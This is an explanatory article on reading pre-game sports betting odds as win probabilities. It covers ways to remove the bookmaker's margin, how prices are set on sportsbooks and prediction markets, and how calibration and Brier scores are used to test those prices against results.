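# Pre-game sports betting prices as probability forecasts: calibration, bias and use in backtests

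## How pre-game prices are set and what they pay

Sports betting means staking money on the result of a sporting event, at odds that fix in advance what a winning bet will pay. In the United States it was illegal almost everywhere outside Nevada until 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban. Most states have since legalized it. Legal wagers rose from $6.6 billion in 2018 to more than $165 billion in 2025, according to *Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026), a study of betting odds in the NFL (football), NBA (basketball), MLB (baseball) and NHL (ice hockey).

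The odds on a game can be read as a forecast. A bookmaker who offers a smaller profit on one team than on its opponent is treating the first team as the likelier winner, and the two payouts can be converted into a probability for each side. How reliable those probabilities are depends partly on how the price came about and on who had the chance to bet against it.

### Moneyline, margin and point spread

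The simplest bet is the moneyline, a bet on which team wins. On the Monday before the Los Angeles Chargers played the Kansas City Chiefs in week 15 of the 2025 NFL season, the bookmaker BetMGM offered the Chargers at +165 and the Chiefs at −200. The minus sign marks the favorite and the plus sign the underdog, although both numbers can be negative when the teams are closely matched. A positive number is the profit on a winning $100 bet, and a negative number is the stake needed to win $100.

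| Bet | Moneyline | Stake | Profit if the team wins | Loss if it does not | Decimal odds | Break-even win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chargers | +165 | $100 | $165 | $100 | 2.65 | 37.7% |
| Chiefs | −200 | $200 | $100 | $200 | 1.50 | 66.7% |

Decimal odds, the usual notation in much of Europe, express the same prices as the total returned per dollar staked, including the stake. A $100 bet on the Chargers returns $265 if they win, so their decimal odds are 2.65. A $200 bet on the Chiefs returns $300 if they win, so theirs are 1.50. Decimal odds are convenient because one divided by the odds gives the break-even rate. A bettor who repeatedly backs teams at 2.65 must win 37.7 percent of those bets to break even.

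The two break-even rates add up to 104.4 percent, but the two teams' chances of winning can add up to only 100 percent, ignoring ties, which are very rare. The extra 4.4 points are the margin, also called the overround or the vig. If the bookmaker takes $37.74 on the Chargers and $66.67 on the Chiefs, about $104.40 in all, it pays out $100 whichever team wins and keeps $4.40, or 4.2 percent of the money staked. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, calls this percentage the hold and warns that people use "vig" loosely for the margin, the hold, and the surcharge on a losing bet. Removing the margin from these prices leaves roughly 36 percent for the Chargers and 64 percent for the Chiefs, though there is more than one way to remove it.

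A point spread is a handicap in points that brings a bet on either team close to even. Moskowitz's *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* gives the example of Chicago as a 3.5-point favorite over New York. A bet on Chicago pays only if Chicago wins by four points or more, and a bet on New York pays if New York wins the game or loses by three points or fewer. The half point rules out a tie. If the spread is a whole number and the favorite wins by exactly that many points, the bookmaker refunds the stakes. A bettor on either side usually risks $110 to win $100, a price written as −110. At that price, the break-even rate is 52.4 percent, the bookmaker's margin is 4.8 percent and its hold is 4.5 percent.

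A moneyline accounts for the difference between two teams by varying the payout, while a spread varies a handicap on the score instead. In baseball and hockey, however, the handicap is a standard 1.5 runs or goals, and the payout varies. Converting a spread such as "favored by 3.5" to a win probability takes one more step than converting a moneyline, because it requires an assumption about how widely final margins vary around the spread.

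### Who takes the other side

A bookmaker, or sportsbook, posts odds, accepts stakes against them and pays winning bets itself. At a betting exchange, customers bet against each other: one person backs the Chiefs, another bets against them, and the exchange matches the two and takes a commission from the winner, which can be high. Betfair, the best-known exchange, had rules that let it withhold up to 60 percent of a winning player's profit, according to *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market*, a study of European soccer odds.

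Customers of a prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, also bet against each other, but they do so by trading contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A contract on the Chargers bought at 36 cents earns 64 cents if they win and loses 36 if they do not, which is the same as decimal odds of 2.78 before fees. The seller has in effect paid 64 cents for the Chiefs. The bid is the highest price anyone is currently offering to pay, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) studies Kalshi's NBA contracts and uses the midpoint between the two as the win probability. A buyer who wants to trade immediately pays the ask, so the gap between bid and ask, together with the fees, is a cost much like a bookmaker's margin.

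Prediction markets have grown quickly. In September 2026, ReadWrite's *Prediction Markets Eye 20% of NFL Betting* (2026) reported forecasts that they would take about a fifth of a $40.5 billion NFL betting market for the season. In October 2026 the NBA made its own deal with Kalshi and Polymarket. Ziller (2026) attacked the deal in *The NBA wants in on the action* as a grab for a share of the betting revenue.

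The meaning of a bookmaker's price depends on how the bookmaker operates. Some try to balance the book by adjusting the odds as money arrives, until they owe about the same whichever team wins. They earn a thin margin on a large turnover and treat skilled customers as another source of volume. Others take positions, setting odds by their own judgment. They charge a higher margin to a mostly casual clientele and turn away customers who seem to know too much. The price from a balanced book is something like a vote weighted by money, while the price from a bookmaker that takes positions is an expert's opinion, possibly with a deliberate tilt.

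Sources disagree about whether American sportsbooks try to balance the money bet on each side. According to Sports Business Daily's *Betting lines* (2018), most of them do, although money sometimes piles up on one side minutes before a game. The economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that bookmakers knowingly set prices away from the balancing point to exploit predictable habits of the public, an account that Dmochowski calls the most influential in the field. Many academic studies assumed balanced books. Borghesi (2015), in *Informed Traders and Balanced Books*, avoided the assumption by using the exchange Tradesports, where the prices at which customers traded with one another were visible.

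### From the opening price to the closing price

The opening price is the first one offered on a game. Only a few bookmakers, many of them offshore, take the risk of posting it. Jay Kornegay, who managed the Westgate Superbook in Las Vegas, told Sports Business Daily that offshore bookmakers had typically been taking bets for three hours by the time his book opened, except on its early NFL lines. The time between opening and closing varies by sport. In Moskowitz's data, which end in 2013, it was typically six days for an NFL game and sometimes only a few hours for an NBA game. NBA games now open earlier on Kalshi, where nearly all of the 1,438 games that Angelini and De Angelis collected between April 2025 and May 2026 had a price a full day before tipoff.

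Bookmakers set low maximum bets on opening prices. FTN Fantasy's *Betting 101* explains that they use these prices to collect information from bettors and arrive at better ones. A bookmaker who lets a skilled bettor stake $1,000 at a bad price loses little and learns that the price was bad. Most people who bet at this stage therefore think they have found an error, and small bets can move the price a long way.

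The Las Vegas bookmaker Circa is one of the few to post lines early. In one week of college football, early bettors moved its line on Southern Mississippi, at home to Florida Atlantic, from a 6-point underdog to a 2-point underdog, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Biggest line moves on Circa's college football openers*. Metcalf, who set the opening line, said he could see why, since Florida Atlantic had played only one game all season and now had to travel. He expected the market to disagree with a couple of his lines every week.

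Bookmakers adjust their lines according to who is betting as well as how much. A bookmaker quoted in CBS Sports' *What causes sports betting odds to change?* would move a line after a bet of $5,000 or $10,000 from someone the house respected, known in the trade as a "sharp" bettor. Smaller operators then follow the bookmakers known to accept sharp customers, often without having taken a significant bet themselves. Moskowitz names Pinnacle, 5Dimes and BetCRIS as the market setters that other sportsbooks copied in the period he studied.

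*New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* tests this copying with the odds of one bookmaker of each type in six European leagues over the 2012/13 season. SBOBet, which balanced its book, changed its odds far more often than Ladbrokes, which took positions. Changes at SBOBet predicted later changes at Ladbrokes, but not the reverse. Information from skilled bettors thus reached Ladbrokes' prices even though Ladbrokes kept such bettors out. The comparison covers only two firms, but the one-way pattern is hard to explain without copying.

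Maximum bets rise as the game approaches, but not for everybody. Sportsbooks give each account a "stake factor", which scales its largest permitted bet up or down from the default. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission reported in a memo published with its *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) that 0.64 percent of accounts had a reduced limit in December 2024. About seven in ten of these were limited to less than a quarter of the default, and roughly one in eight to less than a hundredth. The reduced accounts tended to belong to players who regularly got better odds than the closing odds, a measure bettors call closing-line value.

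Rex Beyers, a veteran bookmaker, told the gambling news site InGame that in the short run a bettor's record against the closing price is a better sign of skill than wins and losses. Most players in the Massachusetts data had the same stake factor six months later, even when their record against the closing price had changed considerably. InGame also reported that the state has since written a rule requiring sportsbooks to notify bettors of such limits, including those imposed years earlier. A posted price is therefore an offer to ordinary customers, and the bettors most able to profit from a wrong price often cannot stake much on it.

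News also moves prices, and in basketball much of it arrives late. Each team has only five players on the court, so losing one star can change its chances considerably. Under the NBA's older rules, teams gave a first injury designation late in the afternoon before a game but did not have to formally rule a player out until 30 minutes before the start, as Vardon, Amick and Vorkunov described in The Athletic. Starting line-ups are also due 30 minutes before tipoff, according to theScore's *League clarifies rules on traveling, changes to lineup announcements*.

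In December 2025 the NBA tightened its injury-reporting rules. Teams must now resubmit their injury list between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. local time on game day and update it every 15 minutes after that, according to Polacek (2025) in *NBA Reportedly Enacts Sports Betting Policies Around Injury Reporting, More*. The league said it wanted to "diminish the value of confidential information" that insiders could pass to bettors, according to theScore's *NBA tweaks injury reporting rules, still wants changes to prop betting*. More injury news probably now reaches the price by early afternoon, which would make NBA prices from before and after the change slightly less comparable.

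The closing price is the last one before the game starts. A bettor keeps the odds offered when the bet was placed, even if the price later changes. Older research attributes much of the movement between opening and closing prices to informed bettors. *The Economics of Wagering Markets* (Sauer, 1998) surveyed the literature and concluded that informed bettors drive price changes and that these changes improve the forecast. *Informed Traders and Price Variations in the Betting Market* (Gandar, Dare and colleagues, 1998) found that NBA point spreads moved enough by the close to remove the biases in the opening spreads.

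### Efficient markets, weakly and strongly

Economists discuss all this under the heading of the efficient-market hypothesis. Eugene Fama's 1991 wording, that "security prices fully reflect all available information", is a standard definition according to Vaughan Williams, in *Information Efficiency in Financial and Betting Markets*. Applied to betting, the hypothesis has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form holds that no rule based on public information makes a profit after costs. The strong form holds that the price, once the margin is out of it, equals the true probability, meaning the chance of a win given everything known before the game. (Finance textbooks use the same two labels differently, to sort the hypothesis by the kind of information that prices contain.)

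The Chargers–Chiefs game shows how the weak form can hold while the strong form fails. A bet on the Chiefs at −200 makes money in the long run only if their true chance of winning is above 66.7 percent, and a bet on the Chargers at +165 does so only if the Chiefs' true chance is below 62.3 percent. Between those figures both bets lose on average, so no bettor has a reason to correct the price. Because of the margin, the forecast of 64 percent could therefore be wrong, and stay wrong, as long as the Chiefs' true chance is within this 4.4-point band.

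In the 2021 published version of his paper, Moskowitz found that prices show momentum, with bettors pushing them too far toward teams that have done well lately, but that the resulting returns are too small to cover the costs of betting. This contradicts the strong form but is consistent with the weak one. Angelini and De Angelis use a benchmark slightly less strict than the strong form, in which the price equals the probability given public information plus an unpredictable error.

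Economists study betting markets because they are unusually good places to test such claims. Nobody ever learns the correct price of a share, because a share has no final date and its value may depend on what investors do. A high return on a share could also be a reward for risk, so any test of whether its price was right also tests a theory of risk. A bet on the Chiefs avoids both problems. The game settles the bet's value within hours, betting does not affect the score (except in fixed games, which Moskowitz considers extremely rare in the major leagues), and the result is unrelated to the state of the economy.

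A game's final score does not show a team's true chance of winning. Whether the Chiefs win or lose, their true chance could have been 64 percent or 55 percent, so judging whether the price was accurate requires results from many games.

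## Turning odds into a probability

The break-even rates on the Chargers and the Chiefs, 37.7 and 66.7 percent, are the teams' raw probabilities. Turning them into a forecast means removing the bookmaker's margin of 4.4 points, and the odds alone do not show how much of it was added to each team. Removing it all from the Chiefs would leave the Chargers at 37.7 percent, and removing it all from the Chargers would leave them at 33.3. The methods in common use give a figure between these two. Choosing a method means guessing how the bookmaker split its margin between the teams.

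### Formulas for removing the margin

In the formulas, q is a team's raw probability, S is the sum of the two raw probabilities, and p is the team's probability after the margin is removed.

Proportional scaling, also called normalization or the multiplicative method, divides each raw probability by the sum:

p = q / S

This method gives the Chargers a 36.1 percent chance of winning and the Chiefs 63.9 percent. *Predictability in Major League Sports* and most other studies use it. It is correct if the bookmaker takes the same cut from every dollar bet on either team. At these probabilities, a $100 bet on either team loses $4.22 on average.

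Equal subtraction takes the same number of points off each team:

p = q − (S − 1) / 2

Half of 4.4 points is 2.2, which gives the Chargers 35.5 percent and the Chiefs 64.5. The 2.2 points are a larger share of the Chargers' raw 37.7 percent than of the Chiefs' 66.7, so if this method is right, the Chargers are the worse bet. In races with many runners, equal subtraction can produce negative probabilities. *Adjusting Bookmaker's Odds to Allow for Overround* (Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram, 2017) gives an example with six runners whose raw probabilities add up to 125 percent. Subtracting a sixth of the excess from each leaves the two weakest below zero. This cannot happen with two teams, because the underdog's probability is (1 − d)/2, where d is the gap between the raw probabilities, and d is always less than one.

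The power method, which Clarke and his co-authors described, raises each raw probability to the same power:

p = qᵏ, with k chosen so that the probabilities add up to one

Here the exponent k is about 1.071, which gives 35.2 percent for the Chargers and 64.8 percent for the Chiefs. Raising a probability to a power above one shrinks it, and shrinks a longshot's probability by a larger percentage than a favorite's. The results always stay between zero and one. The method is right if the same exponent links the raw and true probabilities of every competitor in the event.

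Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, proposed another formula. They start from a bookmaker that wants the same profit whatever the result, which requires the stakes on each outcome to be proportional to its raw probability. They then treat each raw probability as an estimate from a sample whose size is proportional to those stakes. That makes its standard error proportional to √(1 − q), and they subtract the same number of standard errors from each outcome:

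p = q − c√(1 − q), with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one

The Chargers' implied probability falls by 2.5 percentage points and the Chiefs' by 1.9, almost exactly matching the power method. The derivation depends on balanced books, but not every bookmaker tries to balance them.

There are many other formulas, but several are equivalent. Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *The Conversion of Money Lines into Win Probabilities*, collected seven from the research literature and found that they reduce to three. Two of these are proportional scaling and equal subtraction. The third takes the midpoint of the two moneylines, here 182.5, and treats it as a fair price for both sides, which puts the Chiefs at 64.6 percent. Berkowitz and his co-authors advise against it because they see no good reason to average the quotes that way.

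The methods differ more, relative to the price, for heavier underdogs. The last column of the table shows their results for prices from the college basketball data of Berkowitz and his co-authors, with the underdog at +890 and the favorite at −1150.

| Method | Chargers | Chiefs | Average loss on $100 bet on Chargers | Average loss on $100 bet on Chiefs | Underdog at +890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
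| None (raw probability) | 37.7% | 66.7% | – | – | 10.1% |
| Proportional scaling | 36.1% | 63.9% | $4.22 | $4.22 | 9.9% |
| Equal subtraction | 35.5% | 64.5% | $5.83 | $3.30 | 9.1% |
| Power | 35.2% | 64.8% | $6.67 | $2.83 | 8.6% |
| Goto and colleagues | 35.2% | 64.8% | $6.74 | $2.79 | 8.5% |

### Shin's method and inside information

In two papers from the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin offered an explanation of why a bookmaker might build a larger margin into its odds on longshots. He assumed that a small share of the money bet, z, comes from insiders who already know the winner, and the rest from bettors who do not. The bookmaker cannot tell the two groups apart and loses to the insiders whoever wins. Each insider dollar costs it far more when a longshot wins than when a favorite does, so it protects itself by cutting the odds on longshots more sharply.

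Working backward from the odds gives the probabilities the bookmaker had in mind:

p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)q²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

With three or more outcomes, a computer has to find z by trial and error. With two, there is a direct formula, in which d is the gap between the two raw probabilities:

z = (S − 1)(S − d²) / [S(1 − d²)]

For the Chargers and the Chiefs, d is 0.289 and z is 4.4 percent. Putting these into the formula for p gives 35.5 and 64.5 percent, the same as equal subtraction gives.

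That is no accident. Berkowitz and colleagues used algebra software to show that the two methods always agree when there are two outcomes, and the R Project documentation for *implied*, a software package that converts odds, notes the same equivalence. The proof is short enough to do by hand. Shin's p is the solution of the equation

(1 − z)p² + zp = q²/S

Subtracting the underdog's version of this equation from the favorite's leaves the difference between the two values of p on the left, because they add up to one, and the difference between the two values of q on the right, because they add up to S. The gap between the teams' probabilities is therefore the same before and after the margin is removed, so both probabilities must fall by the same number of percentage points.

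For a basketball game, then, Shin's method offers a reason for using equal subtraction but no new forecast. The reason is not strong, because the model has only insiders to explain the margin. It assumes that competition drives a bookmaker's expected profit to zero, which Berkowitz and his co-authors call untested. With two outcomes, z nearly equals the margin, and the two never differ by more than a tenth of a point in the five examples they work out. A sportsbook that raised its margin to pay for advertising would therefore appear to face more insiders.

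### Which method forecasts best

In the largest recent comparison, Goto and colleagues converted the odds of five bookmakers on 90,014 soccer matches from 2012 to 2024 into probabilities. They scored these probabilities by log loss (lower is better), which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual result.

| Log loss | Bet365 | Bet&Win | Interwetten | Pinnacle | William Hill |
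|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional scaling | 1.00372 | 1.00417 | 1.00575 | 1.00449 | 1.00425 |
| Shin | 1.00336 | 1.00356 | 1.00477 | 1.00432 | 1.00360 |
| Power | 1.00334 | 1.00350 | 1.00455 | 1.00431 | 1.00349 |
| Goto and colleagues | 1.00341 | 1.00349 | 1.00449 | 1.00428 | 1.00359 |

Proportional scaling did worst at every bookmaker, but the differences are tiny. The largest is at Interwetten, where switching from proportional scaling to the paper's own method raised the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual result from 0.3658 to 0.3662. The paper's method was significantly better than the others at three of the five bookmakers, though its smallest lead, over the power method at Bet&Win, was only 0.00001. The power method was significantly better at the other two, Bet365 and William Hill. Averaged over all five, the power method is ahead by only 0.00001.

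They also tested a version of Shin's method from *A family of solutions related to Shin's model for probability forecasts* (Kizildemir, Akin and Alkan, 2025), which uses formulas that need no trial and error. This version was less accurate than the original at every bookmaker except Pinnacle. With two outcomes, the two versions give the same answer.

According to Berkowitz and his co-authors, several earlier researchers also found Shin's probabilities more accurate than proportional ones across a large number of betting markets, including Štrumbelj (2014) in *On determining probability forecasts from betting odds*. Goto and his co-authors rank Clarke's power method slightly ahead of Shin's at all five bookmakers.

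This ranking may not hold for basketball, because soccer matches can end in a draw. Draws are usually longshots, but they did not behave like other longshots. Proportional scaling predicted about the right number of draws, while every method that gave longshots lower probabilities predicted too few, though the shortfall was not always significant. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) also found, in ten seasons of Spanish soccer, that Shin's method tended to give draws a lower probability than proportional scaling did. The soccer scores therefore reflect how well a method estimates the chances of both weak teams and draws, and only the first matters in basketball.

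The best conversion can depend on the type of bet, even for the same soccer matches. Whelan and Hegarty (2025), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, compared the three-way market with the Asian handicap, which is similar to a point spread. Longshots were overpriced in the three-way market but not in the handicap market, although the same bookmakers set both prices.

The evidence from sports with two outcomes is mixed. In Australian football, Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* found that proportional scaling, which it calls the "Basic" method, was the best single choice and worked better on closing prices than on opening ones. In tennis, where heavy underdogs are common, Candila and Scognamillo's *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market* reported that a new formula forecast better than existing ones, at least on the data used to develop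 it. For the four major American leagues, *Predictability in Major League Sports* used proportional scaling and found no sign that the resulting probabilities were too high for longshots. If that is right, the other methods would slightly underestimate the chances of NBA longshots.

Goto has tried his method in Kaggle's annual forecasting contest for the national college basketball tournaments, finishing in the top 10% in five of nine competitions. His entries also involved other data processing, so the results do not isolate the effect of the conversion.

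One formula may also not suit every bookmaker. Goto and his co-authors fitted a model that raises the raw probabilities to a power estimated from past results, then scales them to add up to one. An exponent of one would mean that proportional scaling was right. The estimates ranged from 1.06 for Pinnacle to 1.15 for Interwetten. If these soccer exponents applied to the Chargers' odds, the team's probability would be 35.4 percent with Pinnacle's exponent and 34.2 percent with Interwetten's. That gap is bigger than the one between proportional scaling and the power method.

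### Prices on prediction markets

A prediction market has no bookmaker's margin to remove, but it still shows several prices at once. If the bid for a Chargers contract is 35 cents and the ask is 37, the midpoint is 36. Angelini and De Angelis used the midpoint for Kalshi.

Using the midpoint of the bid and ask amounts to choosing equal subtraction. Someone who wants to hold both teams pays 37 cents for the Chargers and, by taking the other side of the 35-cent bid, 65 cents for the Chiefs, for a total of 102 cents. Subtracting one cent from each price gives the midpoints, 36 and 64. The choice of method hardly matters when the bid and ask are a cent or two apart, but the gap can be 20 cents on a thinly traded game, and the midpoint is then weak evidence of anyone's opinion.

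The last trade price is easier to find in historical data but noisier. In this example, it would be 37 cents if the latest customer was in a hurry to buy and 35 cents if they were in a hurry to sell, even if nothing about the game had changed. It may also be hours old.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, instead averaged every trade before a cutoff time, giving each one a weight equal to its size:

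p = sum of (size × price) / sum of sizes

Jia and his co-authors applied a volume-weighted average price to 3,869 NBA contracts on Polymarket. One small stray trade cannot move this average much, but it also changes slowly after news. If customers trade 9,000 contracts at 60 cents, a star is ruled out, and another 1,000 contracts trade at 50, the average is still 59 cents, while the midpoint and the last trade would both be close to 50. Among the 2026 games they tested, the average's Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) improved from 0.2047 a day before the game to 0.1999 an hour before. Older trades were probably still diluting some of the news from that last day. One remedy is to count only recent trades, as the same researchers did for inflation contracts, using a 24-hour window.

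Even with every cost removed, a price might not equal the average opinion of the people trading. In *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities*, Nash (2018) imagined a bettor and a bookmaker who are each right on average but make random errors. Suppose the true chance is 40 percent. If they agree on a price of 30 percent, the decimal odds are 3.33 and the bettor gains 33 cents per dollar on average. If they agree on 50 percent, the odds are 2.00 and the bettor loses 20 cents per dollar on average. The gain is larger than the loss, so a bookmaker who wants to break even has to offer slightly worse odds on the longshot than the average opinion would justify. This result depends on the bettor staking a fixed number of dollars. When people trade a fixed number of one-dollar contracts, as on Polymarket or Kalshi, the seller loses as much on average from a price ten cents too low as they gain from one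 ten cents too high.

### Combining bookmakers into a consensus

Bookmakers offer different prices on the same game, and a market consensus combines them into one probability. Suppose that, alongside BetMGM's +165 and −200, a second bookmaker offers +175 on the Chargers and −210 on the Chiefs, and a third offers +155 and −180. Proportional scaling gives the Chargers win probabilities of 36.1, 34.9 and 37.9 percent, respectively. The average is 36.3 percent and the median is 36.1 percent.

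The median is safer when one price is out of date. If the third bookmaker had left up an old price that implied 45 percent, the average would rise to 38.7 percent and the median would not change.

The order of averaging and converting slightly affects the result. *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers’ Odds in Professional Tennis* (2025) averages the bookmakers' odds first and scales the resulting probabilities afterward. Odds of 2.00 and 3.00 average 2.50, which gives a raw probability of 40 percent, while their separate raw probabilities average 41.7 percent. Converting and scaling each bookmaker's odds before averaging also removes each bookmaker's margin separately, which is preferable when margins differ.

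A consensus can also give more weight to the bookmakers with the best records, but those records may differ little. In the soccer data of Goto et al., the log loss of the five bookmakers under the power method ranged only from 1.00334 to 1.00455. A better reason for unequal weights is that many small bookmakers copy the market setters. Including ten sportsbooks that follow Pinnacle is close to counting Pinnacle's price ten times, and any that are slow to copy add outdated prices.

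In the example, the best prices are +175 on the Chargers at one bookmaker and −180 on the Chiefs at another. Their break-even rates, 36.4 and 64.3 percent, add up to only 100.6 percent, so a bettor who shops around avoids most of the margin. A strategy test needs the consensus to estimate how likely the Chargers are to win and the best price to calculate what a bet on them pays. The best price is also the one most likely to be a mistake or out of date, so it makes a poor forecast on its own.

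### How much the choice of method matters

Switching from proportional scaling to the power method changes the Chargers' probability by 0.9 percentage points. It changes the +890 underdog's probability by 1.3 points, more than an eighth of its estimated chance of winning.

Differences of that size can change a study's findings. Berkowitz and colleagues divided 21,792 college basketball games into 25 ranges by the favorite's probability. Favorites won significantly more often than their price implied in eight of the ranges with proportional scaling, but in only four with equal subtraction. The strongest favorites were underpriced with either method. Those priced between 92 and 94 percent won 97.0 percent of the time under proportional scaling and 96.0 percent under equal subtraction. These win rates differ because the two methods put slightly different sets of games in that range.

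The choice of conversion method can also create an apparent bias. In 1994, Woodland and Woodland reported that baseball underdogs won more often than their odds implied, the reverse of the usual pattern. They used a formula based on the midpoint of the moneylines, which gives underdogs a lower probability than proportional scaling does. Berkowitz and his co-authors suggest that this formula may have produced the result. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that the choice of method can reverse conclusions about how evenly matched games are, a measure economists use to study attendance.

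Data from a single league will rarely be enough to tell which method is right. For a team priced like the Chargers, detecting a one-percentage-point error at two standard errors would take about 9,200 games at the same odds, and the NBA plays 1,230 regular-season games a year at all odds combined. Berkowitz and his co-authors recommend calculating both proportional and equal-subtraction probabilities and investigating the cause if they disagree.

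## What calibration means and what it leaves out

Prices are calibrated if teams win as often as the prices imply, so that 60 percent of the teams with an implied probability of 60 percent go on to win. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, writes the definition as a formula:

C(p) = E[Y | P = p]

Prices are calibrated if, at every price p, the share of winners among teams priced at p equals p. This share is C(p) = E[Y | P = p], where Y is 1 if the team wins and 0 if it loses, P is the price, and E stands for the average. Weather forecasters call the same property reliability.

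### Plots and regressions

Few teams share exactly the same price, so researchers group similar prices into bins and compare each bin's win rate with its price. A calibration plot shows price on the horizontal axis and win rate on the vertical axis, and calibrated prices lie close to the diagonal. *Predictability in Major League Sports* used ten bins of ten percentage points each. Angelini and De Angelis used five-point bins for Kalshi's NBA contracts.

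Luck moves every point on the plot. The standard error of a win rate gives the typical size of the movement:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a bin's win rate is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the average implied probability and n is the number of games in the bin. *Predictability in Major League Sports* includes 1,621 NBA games in which the home team's implied probability was between 60 and 70 percent. If the average was 65 percent, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,621), or 1.2 points, and a calibrated market would produce a win rate between 62.6 and 67.4 percent about 95 percent of the time. Only 40 games had a home team with an implied probability below 10 percent. If their average was 7 percent, the standard error is 4 points, which makes it hard to distinguish a 7 percent chance from a 3 percent one.

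Even when every price is right, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten bins falls outside its 95 percent range. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed drawing the range on the plot as "consistency bars". The bars are made by simulating the results many times, assuming the forecasts are right, and they show how far win rates can differ from the forecasts by chance.

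The choice of bins also affects how well calibrated forecasts look. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots the same 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and gets three very different diagrams. The paper proposes a method that sets the bins from the data. For betting prices, it starts with the win rate at each price and merges neighboring prices wherever the higher price has the lower win rate, until win rates never fall as prices rise.

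The other common test is a regression of the outcome on the price, which fits a straight line through all the games:

Y = a + b × p

If prices are calibrated, the intercept a is zero and the slope b is one. With a slope of 1.1 and an intercept of −0.05, teams priced at 70 percent win 72 percent of the time and teams priced at 30 percent win 28 percent, so prices are too close to 50 percent. But the same line gives a team priced at 97 percent an impossible 101.7 percent chance of winning. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, avoids this problem by fitting the line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A slope above one still means that prices are too close to 50 percent.

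The regression uses every game at once, so it detects a general tilt better than separate bins do. It can miss errors that cancel out, such as prices that are too high in the 60s and too low in the 70s. It also needs many games to detect a small tilt. With 1,421 games, the slope in Angelini and De Angelis has a standard error of 0.044, so the test would probably miss a true slope of 1.05, at which teams priced at 80 percent win 81.5 percent of the time.

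### One game is one outcome

Those 1,421 games supplied 2,839 contracts, because Kalshi lists one contract for each team. Only one of the two pays out, so the second contract adds no new result. A regression that treats them as separate outcomes gives a standard error too small by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. On a calibration plot, the half below 50% is the half above 50% rotated by 180 degrees.

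Using both contracts also hides some errors. If home teams win two percentage points less often than their prices imply, away teams must win two points more often than theirs, and the errors largely cancel out when a bin contains both. Keeping only the home team's contract reveals the error as an intercept of −0.02.

The problem is far larger with individual trades. Moshrefi analyzed 13 million Kalshi trades on NBA games from 11 weeks of 2026. The league plays about 50 games a week, so the trades cover at most 600 or so games, with an average of more than 20,000 trades per game. For a win rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 600 games, whereas it would be about 0.01 points with 13 million independent outcomes.

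The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by game, as Angelini and De Angelis did. This adds up the errors of all the contracts or trades on a game before squaring them, so 20,000 trades that were all wrong together count as one mistake. Clustering can change the conclusion. Le found that the calibration slope for political contracts on Polymarket was 0.28 higher for large trades than for trades of a single contract. The original 95 percent interval, from 0.03 to 0.54, excluded zero, but clustering by market widened it to between −0.31 and 1.12, which includes zero. The bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues draw around a calibration plot also assume independent cases, so they would be much too narrow on trade data.

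Pooling trades also weights each game by its number of trades. A playoff game with 100,000 trades counts as much as 100 quiet games with 1,000 each, so one upset in it can distort the whole calibration plot. A test of pre-game prices as forecasts needs one price per game, taken at a fixed time.

### The Brier score and its three parts

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In the NBA data of *Predictability in Major League Sports*, home teams won 57.06 percent of games. A forecaster who gave every home team a 57.06 percent chance would therefore be perfectly calibrated on those games, but the forecast would be the same for the best team in the league as for the worst. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out more generally that the overall frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, though not an informative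 one.

The Brier score, the average of (p − Y)², measures both qualities together. A 64 percent forecast for the Chiefs scores 0.13 if they win and 0.41 if they lose. If their true chance is q, the average score of a forecast p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second part is the penalty for error, which is smallest when the forecaster states the true chance. A forecast that is wrong by three percentage points adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, while luck adds about 0.23 in a game like the Chiefs'. This is why good forecasters' scores differ only in the third decimal place.

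In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the score of a whole set of forecasts into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(wₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(wₖ − w)²

uncertainty = w(1 − w)

N is the number of games, nₖ is the number with forecast pₖ, wₖ is the win rate in those games, and w is the win rate in all games. Reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely winners from likely losers, so higher is better. Uncertainty does not depend on the forecaster.

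In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert found a simpler way to calculate the three parts, by comparing the scores of three forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the home team an 80 percent chance in 500 games and a 40 percent chance in another 500, and home teams win 375 of the first group and 225 of the second.

| Forecast | Probability in first 500 games | Probability in other 500 games | Brier score |
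|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 0.2200 |
| Recalibrated to the actual win rates | 75% | 45% | 0.2175 |
| Overall win rate | 60% | 60% | 0.2400 |

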